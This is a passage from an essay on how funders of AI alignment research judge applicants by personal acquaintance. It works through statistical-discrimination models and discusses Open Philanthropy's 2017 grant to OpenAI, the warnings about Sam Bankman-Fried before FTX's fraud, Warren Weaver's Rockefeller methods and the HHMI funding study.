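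If the officer scores her acquaintance at 2 on both counts, she should estimate his ability at about 1.05. If the stranger's proposal also scores 2, it is her only evidence about him. Proposals in her field are weak evidence of ability, so its weight is only 0.11 ÷ 1.11, or 0.10. She should therefore estimate his ability at 0.2, even though the two proposals are equally good.

If the field develops better standards and the variance of the proposal's error falls to 0.25, the proposal's precision rises to 4. The acquaintance then gives the proposal a weight of 0.67 and the impression only 0.17. With the same scores as before, the acquaintance's estimate is 1.67 and the stranger's is 1.6, so the impression matters much less than it did, though it is just as accurate.

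### Why equally able strangers are turned down

Assume the funder gives a grant to anyone whose estimated ability is above 1. She has no preference for people she knows, she makes no systematic mistakes, and strangers are just as able as acquaintances.

| | Hard-to-judge field | Easy-to-judge field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the proposal's error | 9 | 0.25 |
| Acquaintances: weight on proposal | 0.05 | 0.67 |
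| Acquaintances: weight on impression | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Strangers: weight on proposal | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Acquaintances who pass | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Strangers who pass | 0.08% | 13.2% |

In the hard-to-judge field, an acquaintance is about 100 times as likely as a stranger to get a grant, because weak evidence keeps the funder's estimates of strangers' ability close to the average. The estimates have a standard deviation of only 0.32 for strangers and 0.73 for acquaintances, so the bar of 1 is more than three standard deviations above the average for strangers and 1.38 for acquaintances. A stranger would need a proposal score of 10 to pass, compared with 1.25 in the easy-to-judge field. Among 1,000 strangers, about 159 have an ability above 1, but the funder supports fewer than one of them on average.

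This reasoning comes from economists' work on statistical discrimination, in which employers treat groups differently because they have different information about each group. Edmund Phelps published an early model in 1972, and Aigner and Cain restated and criticized it in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977). In their version, an employer sees a test score and moves its estimate of each worker toward the group average, moving it further when the test is less reliable. They noted that an unreliable test need not lower a group's average pay if everybody gets a job, because it lowers pay for the group's high scorers but raises it for the low scorers.

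Aigner and Cain showed that a cutoff changes this result, using a model from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. Low scorers no longer gain from an unreliable test, because nobody hires them, while high scorers still lose. In their extreme example, a test measures one group perfectly and another not at all, and the employer hires half of the first group and none of the second. Aigner and Cain thought the model was more relevant to college admissions than to most jobs. It suits grantmaking well, since most applicants get nothing.

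A funder who ranks applicants and picks the best faces the same problem. Cornell and Welch (1996), in *Culture, Information, and Screening Discrimination*, found that employers who can judge members of their own group more accurately will probably choose one of them when they hire the top candidate from a large pool. Suppose the funder in the hard-to-judge field compares 10 acquaintances with 90 strangers. Her highest estimate will average about 1.12 among the acquaintances and 0.78 among the strangers. She will therefore usually choose an acquaintance, although the ablest person in the pool is a stranger nine times out of ten.

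These results support both sides of the dispute over trust-based funding. The funder is right to rely on her impression, because she would choose worse grantees if she ignored it. Critics are also right that able outsiders have almost no chance, even if no one is prejudiced. An unbiased funder in such a field would also produce a grant list full of acquaintances, so the list alone is not proof of favoritism.

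### When the impression is wrong

So far the funder's impressions have been noisy but right on average. Suppose instead that she likes the people she knows and rates them all one point too high without realizing it. Her estimate of each acquaintance rises by that point times the weight she gives her impression, which is 0.47 in the hard-to-judge field and 0.17 in the easy-to-judge one. The share of acquaintances who get a grant rises from 8.4 to 23.4 percent in the hard-to-judge field, but only from 13.7 to 18.1 percent in the easy-to-judge one. The bias does more damage in the hard-to-judge field because impressions are more useful there, so the funder relies on them more.

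The bias also lowers the quality of the grants. The acquaintances she funds in the hard-to-judge field have an average ability of 0.95, compared with 1.33 without the bias. The 0.95 average is below her own bar, though she believes it is 1.42.

She could subtract the bias if she knew how large it was, which is why Aigner and Cain treat a constant error in a test as harmless. They also doubted that employers would keep making such mistakes, since competitors with more accurate beliefs would hire better workers for the same money and drive the mistaken employers out of business. That argument doesn't carry over to foundations, which don't go out of business when they pick the wrong researchers.

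Overconfidence can be even worse than affection. Suppose a funder's impressions are right on average but have an error variance of 9, as proposals do, while she still believes it is 1. She will fund about 26 percent of the people she knows, and their average ability will be 0.43. If she understood how little she knew, she would fund about 1 percent. The case for relying on acquaintance therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption that an impression is far more accurate than a proposal. The lending studies make this plausible for borrowers. A funder of alignment research has few results of her own to estimate how accurate her impressions are, and psychological evidence on impressions gives her reasons to be careful.

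Reliability and bias can also have opposite effects on the results of grants. Borjas and Goldberg noticed this with job tests in *Biased Screening and Discrimination in the Labor Market*. Workers from a group that the test measures more accurately tend to be better once hired, while workers from a group that it favors tend to be worse. In the hard-to-judge field, the few strangers who pass have an average ability of 1.09. Funded acquaintances average 1.33 if the funder is unbiased and 0.95 if she favors them by one point. If funded acquaintances do better than funded strangers, the reason may be that the funder knew more about them, rather than that she held strangers to a lower standard.

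### Five referees who make the same mistake

A funder who distrusts her own impression can ask other people. She gains less than she might expect if they tend to be wrong about the same researchers. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When n referees are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number is

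n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five referees whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth about 1.5 independent referees (5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6)). Averaging their opinions cancels the errors peculiar to each of them but leaves the error they share. Even an unlimited number of such referees would be worth only about 1.7 independent ones (1 ÷ 0.6). Adding a sixth referee from the same circle raises the total by only 0.03, while adding one whose errors are unrelated to theirs raises it by 1.

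A funder who treats all five referees as independent will trust them too much. Suppose she has never met an applicant in the hard-to-judge field. His proposal scores 0, and five referees, each as accurate as her own impressions, give him an average of 1.5. If she treats them as independent, she gives their average a weight of 0.82 and estimates his ability at 1.23, so he gets the grant. Because the referees are not independent, the correct weight is 0.57, which lowers the estimate to 0.85, below the bar for funding.

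The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured it for recommendations in AI safety. Some correlation is likely, though. When Cooke and Kallen compared experts' estimates in one study with known answers, the experts all tended to err in the same direction. People who trained together and discuss the same researchers with each other have more chances than most to form the same opinion.

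### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that errors in the proposal score are independent of errors in the funder's impression of the researcher. In practice, a funder who admires someone may read his proposal more generously. She then counts one favorable feeling twice, so high scores on both are weaker evidence than they seem. Having someone else score the proposals without names would make the errors more independent, although in a small field the scorer may guess who wrote them.

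Acquaintances and strangers may also differ in ability. A funder who meets researchers through selective training programs may know an unusually able group, and she should then start by assuming a higher average ability for them. If she meets people because they share her views or live nearby, she has no reason to do so. The model also leaves out values and treats competence and judgment as a single quantity, though an impression formed in conversation may be accurate about only one of them.

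The funder in the model makes each decision once, using only the evidence she already has. Real funders can gather more, for example by giving a stranger a small trial grant. If researchers learn that acquaintance matters so much, some will take time away from research to get to know funders, and strangers with a 0.08 percent chance may not bother to apply.

The last omission matters most for hits-based giving. The funder in the model considers only her best estimate of each person's ability, not how uncertain that estimate is. Aigner and Cain considered employers who dislike uncertainty and so pay less to workers they cannot judge well. A funder looking for rare, very large successes has the opposite incentive. If an acquaintance and a stranger in the hard-to-judge field both have an estimated ability of exactly 1, the chance that their true ability is above 2 is about 7 percent for the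 acquaintance and about 15 percent for the stranger, because the funder's estimate of the stranger is less certain. If most of the value comes from people that exceptional, she should choose the stranger when the estimates are tied, and might sensibly set a lower bar for people she has never met.

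## Trust in a researcher's values

Suppose the program officer's acquaintance succeeds, and his method lets people supervise an AI on work they cannot check themselves. A company could use it to train a more capable model, because better supervision gives the model better feedback. He could publish the method, sell it, or first show it privately to people who work on safety. The officer can't tell from her estimate of his ability which he would do.

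Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The technique later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. A funder who worries about faster progress in AI therefore has reason to ask what applicants would do if their research succeeded.

A funder also has a more ordinary reason to care about a researcher's values. A grantee with few obligations can spend a year on whatever helps his career, and she may never find out that he had better options. Karnofsky prefers to attach few or no conditions to grants, which means relying on grantees' own motives for much of what a contract would otherwise secure.

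### Paying people who already want the result

Economists have studied this problem in schools, hospitals and charities, where many workers care about the result as well as the pay. In a model from Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level, e, which equals the project's chance of success and costs the worker e² ÷ 2. The employer cannot see the effort, so he can offer only a fixed wage and a bonus, b, for success. Success may also be worth something to the worker for its own sake, an amount θ. The worker then chooses

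e = b + θ

If success is worth π to the employer, and the worker has no attractive offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is

b = (π − θ) ÷ 2

or nothing at all if the worker values success more than he does.

Suppose a project's success is worth 0.6 to the employer. If the worker doesn't care whether it succeeds, the employer should offer a bonus of 0.3, and the project will have a 30 percent chance of success. If success is also worth 0.3 to the worker, the best bonus falls to 0.15, but the worker puts in more effort and the chance of success rises to 45 percent.

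Research grants seldom include a bonus for success. Without a bonus, the committed worker's project has a 30 percent chance of success and the indifferent worker's has none. Zero is too low an estimate for real researchers, who may enjoy the problem or want a good reputation and another grant. But those motives can lead them to do work that impresses colleagues, which may not be what the funder wanted.

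Workers may also care about different missions. Two doctors who both want to help patients may disagree about how to treat them, and each will work harder in a hospital that shares his or her approach. Besley and Ghatak therefore emphasize choosing the right people over paying them to behave differently. They add that a donor who makes a gift conditional on a new mission may discourage staff who believed in the old one. This supports Karnofsky's hands-off approach.

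The model assumes, however, that employers know exactly what each worker cares about. A funder has to find this out, and applicants have a reason to mislead her. Someone indifferent to the mission gains by sounding committed, because he could then collect a grant with no bonus and do very little.

Even a perfect match can keep an employer from adopting a better approach. In the example, the employer's payoff rises with the sum of what success is worth to him and to the worker, which is 0.9. Suppose a new approach would raise the value of success from 0.6 to 0.7 for him but lower it to 0.1 for the worker, who dislikes the approach. The sum would fall to 0.8, so the employer keeps the old approach. Besley and Ghatak use this reasoning to explain why public agencies resist change, and suggest that it also applies to advocacy groups. A research group whose members are devoted to one approach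 to alignment could have the same trouble giving it up.

### Goals, honesty and beliefs

Hardwig (1991) argued that science depends on trust in colleagues' character. Members of a large collaboration cannot repeat all of one another's work, so they rely on each other to be truthful as well as competent. The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* makes the same point about scientists in general, since even those who work alone build on other people's results. Kappel's *Believing on Trust* (2014) starts from Hardwig's cases and gives an account of how this kind of trust can justify a belief.

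Hardwig's argument supports caring about honesty, but honesty is only part of what funders mean by values. A physicist can rely on an honest colleague's measurements without knowing why he went into physics. A funder who calls a researcher "value-aligned" may mean that they share goals, such as preventing a catastrophe from AI. She may instead mean that he is honest, so he reports bad results and keeps promises even when doing so is against his interests. Or she may mean that they share beliefs, for example about how soon dangerous AI will arrive and which research could help.

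A researcher may have some of these qualities and lack others. Someone who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may exaggerate his results because he thinks the cause needs the money. A scrupulously honest researcher may care mostly about prestige. A person who shares the funder's goals and never lies may think the funder's favorite approach is hopeless.

Beliefs are the easiest to observe because people state them in conversation. Honesty is harder to observe because it shows mainly when someone would gain by lying. Funders may therefore judge a visible trait instead of the one they need, as English scientists did in the 17th century. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the historian Steven Shapin found that the early Royal Society broadly trusted gentlemen's reports. Its members thought that a free man had no motive to lie and that a virtuous one was committed to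 the truth, so in practice they treated a man's social rank as evidence about his experiments.

In a movement, funders can also mistake shared opinions for shared values. Suppose the program officer thinks that anyone who took AI risk seriously would work on supervising AI systems. An applicant who prefers to work on the mathematical definition of a goal will then seem not to take the risk seriously, even though he only disagrees about what would help. Applicants who learn what she believes can also pass her test by repeating it.

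Such a test is expensive when nobody knows which approach is right. Suppose exactly one of three approaches to alignment can work. The officer gives her favorite a 40 percent chance of being the right one and the others 30 percent each. She can fund nine teams, and each team on the right approach has an independent 20 percent chance of solving the problem. If she funds only teams that share her opinion, the chance of a solution is

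0.40 × (1 − 0.8⁹) = 35 percent

With three teams on each approach, some teams are certain to be on the right one, and the chance is

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent

Nine like-minded teams are the better choice only if the funder is more than 56 percent sure of her favorite. If she has good reason for that much confidence, she should concentrate her grants. In a field without agreed standards, though, she may feel just as confident without good reason, especially if the people around her agree with her.

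### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit AI laboratory, $10 million a year for three years. Most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art in AI, and the money was for general support, not a specific safety project. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with another board member, and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research and closer study of future policy problems.

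Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks. It wanted to be close to such an organization before then. It also said that fully explaining its thinking about the grant's size would be "prohibitively difficult".

Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned", citing their interest in AI's effects on society and their concern about its risks. The two organizations had once disagreed about whether distributing AI broadly would make it safer. OpenAI had since published statements closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any "clear disagreements". It still expected some, and it counted the two groups' different starting assumptions as a reason to work together, so it was not simply testing for agreement. But the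 evidence it cited concerned the leaders' goals and beliefs, and was little guide to how they would act if safety conflicted with money or competition. Karnofsky's board seat offered some protection, since he could watch the leaders and argue with them.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisors to judge that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best organizations for such a partnership, so people at OpenAI may have helped make the case for it. Staff had also spoken with other AI labs and safety groups. Open Philanthropy expected its informal ties with OpenAI to improve communication, which fits Karnofsky's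 earlier refusal to exclude friends from funding.

Readers can still see these relationships partly because Open Philanthropy made an exception for the grant. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such information in 2017 and removed most of its earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant.

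By the end of 2021, both Amodeis and Christiano had left OpenAI, and Karnofsky had left its board. The Amodeis left to help found a rival, Anthropic. A funder who trusts an organization because of its people has to consider that they may leave while the organization keeps what the money helped build.

Later assessments differ on how much the grant changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a forum discussion, a defender who had reread messages from 2016 and spoken with Karnofsky thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the money. It would probably have raised its next funding round and created its for-profit company sooner, the defender thought, or its other backers would have given more. The defender said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and pressed the leadership to spend time on them, but admitted that a board member's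 influence is hard to establish.

A critic in the same discussion replied that AI research is partly a matter of luck, so extra money buys extra chances at a breakthrough. The critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1 percent chance of winning. If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of at least one winner from 63 to 73 percent. If it could already afford 1,000, another 30 would make almost no difference. The critic accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had much more money available, and the defender pointed to pledges of up to $1 billion from the original funders. So the extent to which the $30 million sped OpenAI up depends largely on how much of the pledged money it could have used.

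The defender's argument about money is a weaker defense of the partnership, which was the main reason for the grant. If OpenAI would have gone ahead anyway, the grant probably did little to speed it up, but Karnofsky's presence still had to accomplish something worth $30 million. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities. "Making room" for safety concerns is a weak answer to that question, though boardroom pressure may have had effects outsiders never saw. A later critic thought the grant looked terrible in hindsight and called for public reflection on what had gone wrong.

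### What people knew about Sam Bankman-Fried

Members of the effective altruism movement financed Sam Bankman-Fried before he became best known there as a donor. William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, met him in 2013 and persuaded him to take a high-paying job and give his earnings away. In 2017 Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, with Tara Mac Aulay, the centre's former chief executive. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023), one donor from the movement invested $6 million and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million. People familiar with the deals told the magazine that Alameda would never have got such favorable terms elsewhere.

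At a meeting in April 2018, Mac Aulay and three other executives at the firm asked Bankman-Fried to resign. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results, and warned that he would lie for his own gain. He refused, so the four left, along with about half of the 30 employees. TIME reported that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, who had worked on Open Philanthropy's grants to the movement. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. Bankman-Fried left the Centre for Effective Altruism's board in 2019, the year he started FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange.

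FTX made Bankman-Fried a billionaire. In 2022 he set up the FTX Future Fund with Beckstead in charge, and in less than nine months it gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes, including about $33 million to organizations with ties to MacAskill, who advised the fund. FTX collapsed that November. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and their colleagues apologized to grantees for the painful position many of them were now in.

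A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. The judge put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, as Neumeister (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*. Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

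The people who raised concerns in 2018 told TIME that they did not foresee the fraud. Effective Ventures, the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* reports that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the crimes. Halperin (2023) added that three cooperating witnesses testified at the trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew. Effective Ventures published no further details, so the finding does not show how its leaders handled the earlier warnings. Even *We need an independent investigation*, a post critical of those leaders, calls it very unlikely that they should have anticipated the fraud.

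The warnings did contain evidence about Bankman-Fried's honesty, but some people weighed it against evidence about his goals. Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, described making this mistake in *A personal reflection on SBF* (2023, posted as So8res). By late 2020, friends' stories had given him the impression that Bankman-Fried was ruthless and willing to break informal agreements. When one of these friends asked whether it would be good if Bankman-Fried became very successful, Soares guessed that it would, because he took the question to be whether Bankman-Fried secretly wanted power for himself. He thought the altruism was real, so he weighed it against the stories and ended up unsure. When Bankman-Fried began funding work on pandemics and nuclear war, that seemed to count in his favor too. Soares later realized that the two kinds of evidence did not conflict, since a person can want to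 do good and do great harm in pursuing it.

MacAskill made a similar substitution in 2022, when he offered to introduce Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. Musk asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill replied, "Very much so!" and said Bankman-Fried was dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. Someone considering a business partner also needs to know whether that person is honest about money.

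MacAskill has since given his own account. He remembers hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless and managed people badly, and that those who left Alameda expected it to fail. The investor closest to the dispute kept some money in the firm. When Alameda and FTX then prospered, with backing from leading venture capital firms, MacAskill concluded that the critics had been wrong or that Bankman-Fried had matured. Several of those who had left came to the same view, and some traded on FTX. One former employee blamed Bankman-Fried for much of Alameda's early trouble, but also recalled that Bankman-Fried had paid out an unfinished equity agreement more generously than he had to.

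This account makes the trust easier to understand, but it does not fully match TIME's, in which people told MacAskill directly about dishonesty. It also treats a critic's wrong prediction as good evidence against a separate accusation, which is an easy mistake to make with any critic. The departing staff had predicted that Alameda would fail and had said that Bankman-Fried misled people. His success disproved the prediction and made the staff look less reliable in general, but it was poor evidence that he was honest, because someone who deceives investors and takes large risks can be very successful for a while.

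Through personal acquaintance, people in this network had learned things that most of FTX's customers never knew, but their relationships also affected how they used that information. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of earlier disputes at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a senior member of the movement told TIME. Another former Alameda employee kept quiet partly because Bankman-Fried was close to MacAskill, and speaking up might have hurt people's chances of future jobs in the movement. After 2021, Bankman-Fried was paying for much of the movement's work, which gave his former critics more reason to make peace with him and made their later friendliness weaker evidence that he could be trusted than it looked.

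People with doubts also failed to pool them. One member of the movement estimated in November 2021 that FTX's customers had a 10 percent chance each year of losing their money, and lowered this to 5 percent the following March. This person was worried about hacking and bad investments, not theft, and struggled to interest others in the subject. Venture capitalists who had never belonged to the network also missed the fraud, so its members were not unusually bad at detecting it. But members had heard enough to justify withholding a personal recommendation of Sam Bankman-Fried, even if they could not have known that he was stealing.

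### Two cases and a failure rate

A defender of trust-based funding can reply that these cases are weak evidence of how often such trust fails. Two failures would be 10 percent if funders had relied on their judgment of 20 people's values, but only 0.2 percent if they had done so for 1,000. Nobody has published how many people funders have trusted this way, and people hear far more about a spectacular fraud than about hundreds of grantees who did honest work. Karnofsky's list of philanthropic hits had a similar problem, since it collected successes without counting all the attempts. Critics also can't just count the OpenAI grant as a failure, because people still disagree about what it changed.

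One critic commenting on MacAskill's *Personal reflections on FTX* argued that bad luck was not a convincing explanation. By the critic's count, members of the movement had committed more than 10 percent of the largest financial frauds in history, though they accounted for less than 0.1 percent of startups. If each of the ten largest frauds had a 0.1 percent chance of coming from the movement, the chance of at least one would be only about 1 percent.

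But the critic chose this group after the fraud. If Bankman-Fried had belonged to a small church, someone could have done the same calculation for its members. The percentage also depends on where the list ends, since one fraud is 10 percent of a top ten and 1 percent of a top hundred. The critic had other reasons for suspicion, including several crypto-related crimes in and around the movement and the possibility that its way of reasoning had encouraged risky or dishonest behavior. Those deserve investigation, but they concern how often the movement produces fraud, while a funder choosing alignment researchers needs to know how often she misjudges applicants' values.

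Even a low failure rate could mean large average losses, because failures vary in size as much as successes do. If one trusted person in 1,000 caused losses of $11 billion, the average loss would be $11 million per person, far more than most research grants. That figure would be far too high for a mathematician who controls nobody else's money, but it is more relevant to someone who will run a financial company or lead an AI laboratory. Funders have the most reason to ask about such a person's honesty separately from their goals.

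## Funding people instead of projects in science

A funder who trusts a researcher's competence, judgment and values has little reason to approve each experiment in advance. She can pay him, cover his costs and let him choose the work. Foundations and public agencies have made enough of these grants for economists to compare their results with those of ordinary grants. Many readers thought the best-known comparison vindicated the slogan "fund people, not projects".

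The slogan combines two decisions. A funder has to decide whether to support a person or a particular project, and whether to choose through acquaintance or from records that a stranger could inspect. If the program officer backs her acquaintance's plan for supervising AI systems, she is using acquaintance to choose a project. If she gives an unrestricted grant to a mathematician she has never met because his published proofs impress her, she is funding a person on his track record.

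### Where the main programs fall

José Luis Ricón, who writes about how science is organized, drew a similar distinction on his website, Nintil. This distinction helps sort the programs people cite in this debate. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) makes most of its research awards as R01 grants, each for a specific project that a panel of scientists has scored. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, supports biomedical scientists for years at a time and leaves most choices to them. NIH's Pioneer Award is a smaller program of the same kind. In 2014 Canada's health research agency began dividing its open funding between Foundation grants for scientists and Project grants for projects. The Rockefeller Foundation under Warren Weaver and Venture Research, which the oil company BP funded in the 1980s, relied much more on personal contact.

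| | Mainly supports a person | Mainly supports a project |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen mainly through acquaintance | Rockefeller fellowships; Venture Research | Rockefeller grants for molecular biology |
| Chosen mainly on inspectable records | HHMI investigators; NIH Pioneer Awards; Canada's Foundation grants | NIH R01 grants; Canada's Project grants |

Every program mixes these approaches to some degree. HHMI interviews candidates in the later stages and asks them for a short summary of their planned research. NIH panels score the investigator and the institution along with the project's significance, methods and novelty. Ricón guesses that NIH decisions depend 80 percent on the project, while HHMI's depend 70 percent on the person and Venture Research's depended 90 percent on the person.

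Scientists also blur the line between funding projects and funding people after they have the money. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and they urged him to drop it. NIH funded the application, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. When he applied for a renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, in *NIH Peer Review*, tell this story because they worry that less stubborn scientists will do the safe work that reviewers prefer. But Capecchi's project grant still left him free to pursue the work his reviewers had advised against.

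Funders can also support people they don't know. In a 2011 article in Nature, John Ioannidis, a medical researcher at Stanford, complained that scientists were spending too much of their time on grant applications and argued for funding people. He suggested that funders could give every scientist an equal share or hold a lottery, which would require no judgment of anyone. They could also reward past work, using either reviewers or automatic measures such as citation counts. His argument for funding people therefore doesn't particularly support choosing them through acquaintance.

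Donald Braben, who ran Venture Research, chose scientists through long conversations instead of peer review. Ricón quotes Braben's recollection that before about 1970, tenured academics could usually find modest funds for any problem that interested them, whether or not their colleagues approved. Ricón responds that tenure still offers much the same freedom, and that the real change is that experiments cost more, which forces more scientists to apply for grants. If Ricón is right, researchers who need little equipment have lost less than Braben thought. Braben's program had no comparison group, so its successes cannot show that his conversations picked better scientists than a panel would have.

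### Warren Weaver's visits and informants

Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1959. His background was in mathematics and physics, but he spent much of the division's money on bringing the techniques of physics and chemistry into biology, and he coined the term "molecular biology" for the result. He had to choose among biologists without being one, so his position was much like the program officer's.

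In 1946, expecting to hire new staff, Weaver wrote a booklet of advice called *N.S. Notes on Officers' Techniques*. *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* (Barany, 2018) describes a system in which officers traveled widely, met scientists whenever they could and wrote up the conversations in official diaries. One of Weaver's diaries (Weaver, 1937), arranged by interview and visit, includes a tour of American universities to assess their work in experimental biology. Weaver wanted officers to see scientists at home as well as in the laboratory. With candidates for fellowships, he preferred "sitting on stools and smoking with them" to a formal interview.

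Weaver believed that character affected what a scientist would achieve. In the extracts Nintil reproduces, he mentions a man who was almost certainly the world's leading expert on the genetics of oak trees. The man had no students and no job because he didn't bathe and swore so violently that few people would work with him, which a stranger couldn't have learned from his papers.

Weaver compared choosing from written references to "buying out of a catalogue". He thought that people who write references hide their candidate's faults because they assume others will do the same, and they want to be fair to their own candidate. His remedy was to spend years building close, trusting relationships with many "shrewd and hardheaded scientists" and to talk with them constantly about younger people in their fields. The officers kept what they heard on file, where they could compare different people's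 opinions.

This might work better than letters because someone who discusses dozens of young scientists over several years cannot plausibly call them all brilliant, and the officers can later check which of his predictions came true. He also has less reason to exaggerate if nobody he is discussing has applied for money yet. But the method can only find people the informants have noticed, and informants who all know each other may make the same mistakes, as referees from a single circle do.

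Weaver told officers to avoid becoming socially indebted to scientists, and advised them to give meals and entertainment rather than accept them. Karnofsky kept much less distance from some of the people in his field. Weaver also told officers never to explain a rejection, and to mention a nonexistent "committee" so that applicants would not see how much depended on the officer. These habits protected officers from pressure, but they also prevented scientists from correcting false impressions in the files.

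Weaver set a severe standard for fellowships. Other agencies worried about where to draw the line among candidates of middling promise, but he thought they should stop before reaching those candidates. He compared deciding on a fellowship to asking whether an egg is fresh: "If you need to hesitate at all, the answer is surely no." This is a sensible way to avoid bad grants, but it is hard to reconcile with hits-based giving. Karnofsky expected many of the best ideas to divide experts, and any officer would have hesitated over a person whom half of Weaver's informants admired and half thought misguided.

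The booklet also shows how a funder can discriminate while believing himself fair. Weaver denied any prejudice against women, but he assumed that a woman's scientific career would last about half as long as an equally able man's because she would marry and leave. A woman therefore had to present "a considerably stronger than average case". Barany calls the figure made up. Weaver considered race and religion irrelevant in themselves, but he counted them against a candidate if other people's reactions might limit the candidate's influence as a leader. An officer who followed this advice would pass on the discrimination of others in science, however well he knew the candidate.

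Weaver's grants for molecular biology backed projects as well as people. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, describes him as a manager who chose projects to fit an elaborate plan, helped design some of the research and then looked for scientists who could do it. Henry Dakin, a biochemist whom the foundation consulted in 1934, wanted less planning and more freedom for individual talent. The trustee Raymond Fosdick warned that year that if a foundation announced an interest in a subject, plenty of institutions would "develop a zeal" for studying it. Close contact with officers would have made it even easier for scientists to learn which subjects to show an interest in.

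Molecular biology went on to transform the life sciences, so Weaver has a strong claim to have funded important work. It is much harder to tell how much his judgment of people contributed. According to Kohler, the idea of rebuilding biology on physics and chemistry was already common among biologists in the 1920s. Weaver also had a great deal of money when few other patrons supported academic science, and a less perceptive officer with the same plan and budget might have done nearly as well.

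### What happened to Howard Hughes investigators

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 life scientists whom HHMI appointed in 1993, 1994 and 1995 with a control group of 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and worked with NIH funding. They wanted to know whether the HHMI scientists did more important work after their appointments than they would have done on NIH grants.

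HHMI appointments lasted five years, and the institute usually renewed them at least once. The first review was fairly lenient, and a scientist who failed a review got two more years of support. An NIH grant lasted three to five years, and its funding stopped at once if it was not renewed. HHMI told its scientists to take risks, while NIH reviewers expected preliminary results and a definite plan.

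At the time, universities nominated candidates for a limited number of places. HHMI's judges first cut the list based largely on the candidates' records. They looked for NIH grants, which they took as a sign that a candidate could run a laboratory, and for an important paper that the candidate's former mentor had not co-authored.

The scientists HHMI picked were better than the controls from the start. Before their appointments they had already published 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The authors dealt with this partly by weighting. From each scientist's record, they estimated the probability, p, that HHMI would appoint someone like that. The record included important papers as an independent researcher, NIH funding, career stage, sex, type of degree and type of laboratory. In the usual form of this method, each control then counts in proportion to

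p ÷ (1 − p)

A control with a 50 percent chance of appointment gets a weight of 1, and one with a 5 percent chance gets about 0.05. The first, who more closely resembles an HHMI scientist, therefore counts as much as 19 of the second. The study combined this weighting with a comparison of changes over time, so that any fixed advantage the HHMI group had would cancel out.

On their preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment led to 39 percent more papers overall and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. The HHMI scientists also had more flops, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age. They took up newer topics than the controls, judging by the keywords on their papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

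Azoulay and colleagues considered the flops strong evidence that the scientists were taking more risks, because a panel that only picked talented people should not have produced more failures. But the HHMI scientists also published more. If total output rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, the share of papers that flopped barely changed (1.35 ÷ 1.39 = 0.97), while the share that became major hits rose by about 41 percent (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). These figures are rough because they combine separate estimates, but they fit better with scientists becoming more productive and better at producing hits than with scientists accepting more failures in return for more successes.

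### Whether the appointment caused the success

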